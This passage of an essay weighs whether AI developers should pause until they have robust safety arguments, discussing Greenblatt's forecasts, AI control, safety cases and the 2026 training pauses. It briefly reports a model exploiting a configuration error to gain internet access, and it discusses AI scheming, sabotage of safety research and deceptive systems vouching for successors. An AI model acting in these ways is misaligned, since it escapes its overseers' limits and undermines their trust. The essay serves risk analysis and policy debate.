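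Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also rejects a general halt. In an essay of 30 November 2026, he called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" (reported in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe they could not.

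These objections are stronger against an indefinite wait than against a limited delay. Postponing the deadline by two years gives researchers that much longer to look for a robust plan. But if only the careful developers wait, their rivals may overtake them in that time.

Coral expects a careful project in new territory to take at least 50% longer than a careless one, or two years longer, whichever is less, and calls this a very optimistic estimate. If the careless project takes two years, the careful one needs at least three, so it must start at least a year earlier to finish at the same time. Better tools don't remove this delay, because a rival can use the same tools and skip the checks.

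The fourth premise is therefore the weakest of the four when a single company decides alone. It's more plausible when governments or all the leading companies decide together. But Demski's claim is mainly about what researchers should look for, so somebody could agree with it and still believe that no company will wait for robust plans.

### The logistic success curve

People who favor anything that lowers the risk can argue that even a small improvement helps. Amber argues this about the drone company, saying she would be glad to raise the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%. Coral replies that hard work multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points to its probability.

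She puts the odds against the company at 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice, tactfully given, might make success five times as likely, which would bring the odds to 200,000 to 1. In percentages, the chance of success rises from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. If the odds of success are *o* to 1, the probability is

*p* = *o*/(1 + *o*).

When we plot *p* against the logarithm of *o*, we get an S-shaped logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. The same fivefold improvement in the odds has very different effects along the curve:

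| Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 4.8% | 3.8 |
| 15% | 47% | 32 |
| 50% | 83% | 33 |
| 95% | 99% | 4 |

Coral says it could make a lot of sense to look for improvements to a project that starts with a 15% chance of success. So the curve supports gradual improvement for people who think AI developers have a moderate chance of success. If the chance is close to zero, the curve is a reason to look for a completely different approach.

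It can't show which of these is true. Coral bases her odds of a million to one on her opinion of Mr. Topaz, the head of the drone company, who plans to think about security after he has a working prototype. The leading AI developers employ safety researchers and have paused training, so they are not much like Mr. Topaz, though their precautions could still be inadequate.

Coral also dismisses very small gains too quickly. If failure would kill eight billion people, a gain of 0.0004 percentage points in the chance of success saves 32,000 lives on average. Anyone who gives up that gain should first check that the same effort would achieve more elsewhere.

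### Yudkowsky's lower bar

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky asks for very little. He would accept a powerful AI that performs some vital task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He says he is not asking for provable alignment or absolute certainty, and that he no longer cares which method developers use. But he thinks developers are not on course to achieve even this level of safety.

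He adds that anyone who can make extinction less than near-certain could probably reduce the risk to under 5% with only slightly more effort. The logistic curve helps explain why. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 99.99%, lowering it to 50% means improving the odds of survival by a factor of about 10,000, while going from 50% to 5% takes only a further factor of 19.

Yudkowsky's limit on acceptable risk is 50%, but he still demands a positive argument that gives "justifiable cause to believe" the AI will not kill everyone. He thinks developers need unusual care to have any real chance. Someone who accepts his limit but believes the risk is already 20% doesn't have this reason to insist on a robust plan, because ordinary precautions have met the limit. The two disagree more about the present level of risk than about how much risk is tolerable.

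### Greenblatt's forecast

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, takes the danger seriously but doubts that demanding strong arguments will do much to reduce it. In January 2025 he considered high-assurance safety cases, which would show that a company's AI poses a very low risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. He suggested limiting this risk to 0.25% over the company's lifetime.

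He chose that figure as roughly the level of risk at which it would be acceptable to go ahead without further delay if there were no outside pressure. For comparison, he noted that about 0.7% of people die each year, and about 0.2% of those under 50 in developed countries. If advanced AI would prevent some of those deaths, delaying it also means more people die. He was sympathetic to a limit of 1%. He also thought a limit should ideally cover the whole industry, because ten companies that each create a 0.25% risk could together create a risk of almost 2.5%.

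Greenblatt gave companies less than a 20% chance of producing high-assurance safety cases for AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all mental work that can be done remotely, if they build and use such AI within four years.

One obstacle is theft. A company would probably have to protect its models against the most capable states' highest-priority hacking operations, and Greenblatt thought no company was likely to manage this in four years. The other obstacle is scheming, which he thought reasonably likely to begin with and did not expect existing tests to rule out. Very favourable evidence could lower his estimate to about 3%, but he gave only a 15% chance of getting evidence that good.

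A risk of 3% is still twelve times the limit. To get below 0.25%, he calculated, the company would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of 13 to 1, meaning evidence that is 13 times as likely if the system is safe as if it is dangerous. We can check this by converting 3% into odds of 3 to 97 and dividing by 13:

(3/97) ÷ 13 ≈ 0.0024, or about 0.24%.

The company could get that evidence by showing that people can control the AI even if it schemes. Greenblatt thought control was promising, but he estimated a 40% chance that a company could not reduce the risk even tenfold without becoming hopelessly uncompetitive. A tenfold reduction would leave a risk of 0.31%, still above the limit. A fourfold reduction would leave 0.77%, and he put the chance of failing to achieve even that at 25%.

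### An 80% chance of safety

Greenblatt wrote that an 80% chance of safety might be much easier to reach than high confidence in safety in 80% of possible worlds, so his forecast doesn't mean that he expected disaster.

A developer can build a safe system and still need a very good test to know that it is safe. Suppose that 80 of 100 companies have built safe systems and 20 have built dangerous ones. If nobody can tell them apart, each system has an 80% chance of being safe, and no company can write a high-assurance case. If a test passes every safe system and catches 90% of the dangerous ones, 82 systems pass and two of them are dangerous, so a system that passes still has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. To get that chance below 0.25%, the test has to catch about 99% of the dangerous systems.

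A safety case also has to convince other people. Greenblatt noted that the evidence might persuade an expert who studied it for a long time, but the company might still be unable to write an argument that auditors could check. Demski's first and fourth tests require such an argument, so a plan that would work can still fail them.

AI systems might help with this research before the most dangerous ones arrive. Greenblatt estimated, on fairly optimistic assumptions, that they would add the equivalent of six years of work. But five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to speed up research tenfold, and the company would first need strong evidence that they were not sabotaging it.

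All these figures are Greenblatt's own judgements, and he expected people with different starting beliefs to reach very different estimates. A supporter of robust plans could also accept every number and draw the opposite conclusion, that nobody should build such AI unless it can be shown to be safe. Greenblatt answered that companies would build it anyway. An adequate pause would probably last many years and ruin a company's competitive position. He thought a company notably more responsible than its rivals often shouldn't pause alone, because it could use its AI to reduce the danger from theirs.

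He doubted that companies would pause even if they believed they were imposing a 5% existential risk every year. He expected at least some companies to stop if their leaders thought the risk was above 50%.

### Cheap precautions and risk reports

Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, thinks that AI safety researchers focus far too much on situations in which companies will accept burdensome precautions. He suggests that employees avoid saying how little delay their company would tolerate because it would make the company look reckless. He thinks people outside the companies worry that talking openly about easy precautions will make them seem good enough, and hope that asking for a lot will at least get them something.

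If he is right, researchers who work only on high-assurance safety cases may be designing precautions that nobody will use. Suppose a thorough precaution would remove 90% of a risk but has a 5% chance of being adopted, and a cheap one would remove 30% and has an 80% chance. On average, the thorough one would remove 4.5% of the risk and the cheap one 24%. But political will can change. If a serious accident raised the thorough precaution's chance of adoption to 50%, it would remove 45% of the risk on average, provided somebody had already developed it.

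Joshua Clymer, first author of *Safety Cases*, is more hopeful about the arguments. He doesn't expect companies to provide high assurance against extinction from vastly superhuman AI for at least five years. But he thinks developers could become more than 90% confident that a superintelligence is safe, and perhaps more than 95% with a couple of years of careful research.

His argument begins with an AI that people trust on a limited range of tasks because it has behaved well on similar ones and does not seem to be deceiving its testers. One of those tasks is to develop a second system that people can trust with harder work. The second system develops a third, and so on up to superintelligence. People would not need to understand why the last system is safe, as long as they were right to trust the first.

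With five handovers that each have a 2% chance of going wrong, Adams's theorem guarantees at least 90% confidence in the last system, provided the first system deserved its trust. With twenty handovers, the guarantee falls to 60%. A shared cause could make handovers fail together. For instance, a first system that was hiding its intentions could pass them on to all its successors, and each would vouch for the next.

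For the near future, Clymer prefers risk reports, in which a company describes the dangers it sees without having to persuade anyone that its AI is safe. Risk reports take less work than safety cases, and governments are more likely to accept them because the reports would not automatically delay development. Greenblatt also favours risk reports. He worries that researchers will build tests that could support a safety case but would change nobody's behaviour if they showed danger.

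Demski's tests are still useful for a risk report. A claim such as "We estimate a 5% risk of losing control of this model" has to rest on stated assumptions and sound steps, like any other claim. Only the fifth test clearly doesn't apply, because a risk report doesn't have to conclude that anything is safe. This is also the weakness of risk reports, since a company can honestly report a 5% risk and then go ahead anyway.

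### A choice between three risks

An invented example shows what the demand could cost. A company with a careful safety team has one rival, which is less careful. It estimates the total risk of catastrophe, from both companies together, under three options:

| Option | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The company pauses and the rival continues | 20% |
| Both companies continue | 12% |
| Both companies pause | 2% |

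The company has no robust argument that continuing is safe, so a strict rule would require it to pause. If it pauses and the rival continues, the risk rises from 12% to 20%. Someone who wants the lowest risk the company can achieve alone will tell it to continue.

But the company's decision may affect the rival's. If a pause has a probability *q* of persuading the rival to join, the risk from pausing is

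2% × *q* + 20% × (1 − *q*) = 20% − 18% × *q*.

This is less than 12% when *q* is above 44%. The company could also continue while campaigning for a joint pause. If the campaign had a 20% chance of success, the risk from continuing would fall to 10%, and pausing first would be better only if *q* were above 56%.

The company should also check the assumptions behind its figure of 12%, which are that it is more careful than its rival, that it will use its lead to make AI safer, and that continuing will not make the rival hurry. The rival may believe the same about itself. If both are wrong, the true risk with both continuing might be 25%, and each would be increasing the risk while believing that it was reducing it.

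A company that goes ahead without a robust argument for safety still needs a good argument that going ahead is less dangerous than stopping. It can test that argument the same way, by stating the assumptions and asking someone to look for ways they could be false. A breadth-first plan would also cover what the company will do if it loses its lead or if a rival offers to stop.

### The pauses of 2026

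Greenblatt predicted that no leading company would unilaterally hold off on building AI that outperforms experts just because it lacked a high-assurance safety case. Events in 2026 offer early evidence on whether he was right.

In February, Anthropic weakened a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Greenblatt had pointed out a year earlier that the old policy already allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if another developer went ahead without them.

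After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it was still holding back its largest planned run until it had more evidence of alignment. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI said it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

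In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers raised safety concerns.

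Anthropic followed on 30 November by moving the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and pausing the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, he acknowledged "costly delays" in launching models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

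Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help develop later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, which attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. He said the company might lengthen the wait over time, and would extend the training delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

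Some of this counts against Greenblatt's picture of the industry. He wrote that few companies publicly accepted that slowing down for safety might ever be good. OpenAI now says it will slow or stop the development of systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, and Anthropic's Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down. Both companies have accepted expensive delays, and Anthropic did so without an accident forcing it to.

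His main forecast still holds. He expected companies to delay briefly, and the training pauses lasted from 11 days to a planned six weeks or more. If a high-assurance safety case took three years to produce, six weeks would be about 4% of the time needed. Neither company promised to wait for such a case, and OpenAI resumed training once it had fixed the weaknesses it found and improved its monitoring. The forecast has also not been fully tested, since Amodei says that current models cannot yet create their successors without human involvement.

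The 2026 pauses show that a company will stop for weeks when it knows what it wants to fix. They give little reason to expect a company to wait alone for years until somebody finds a robust argument. For those who demand robust plans, rules that bind every developer are therefore more promising, because developers would pause together. Amodei has proposed one that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds without "corresponding improvements in safety and security". Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI has echoed his call for guardrails. Lawmakers would still have to decide how large an improvement counts as "corresponding" and how a developer must prove it has made one.
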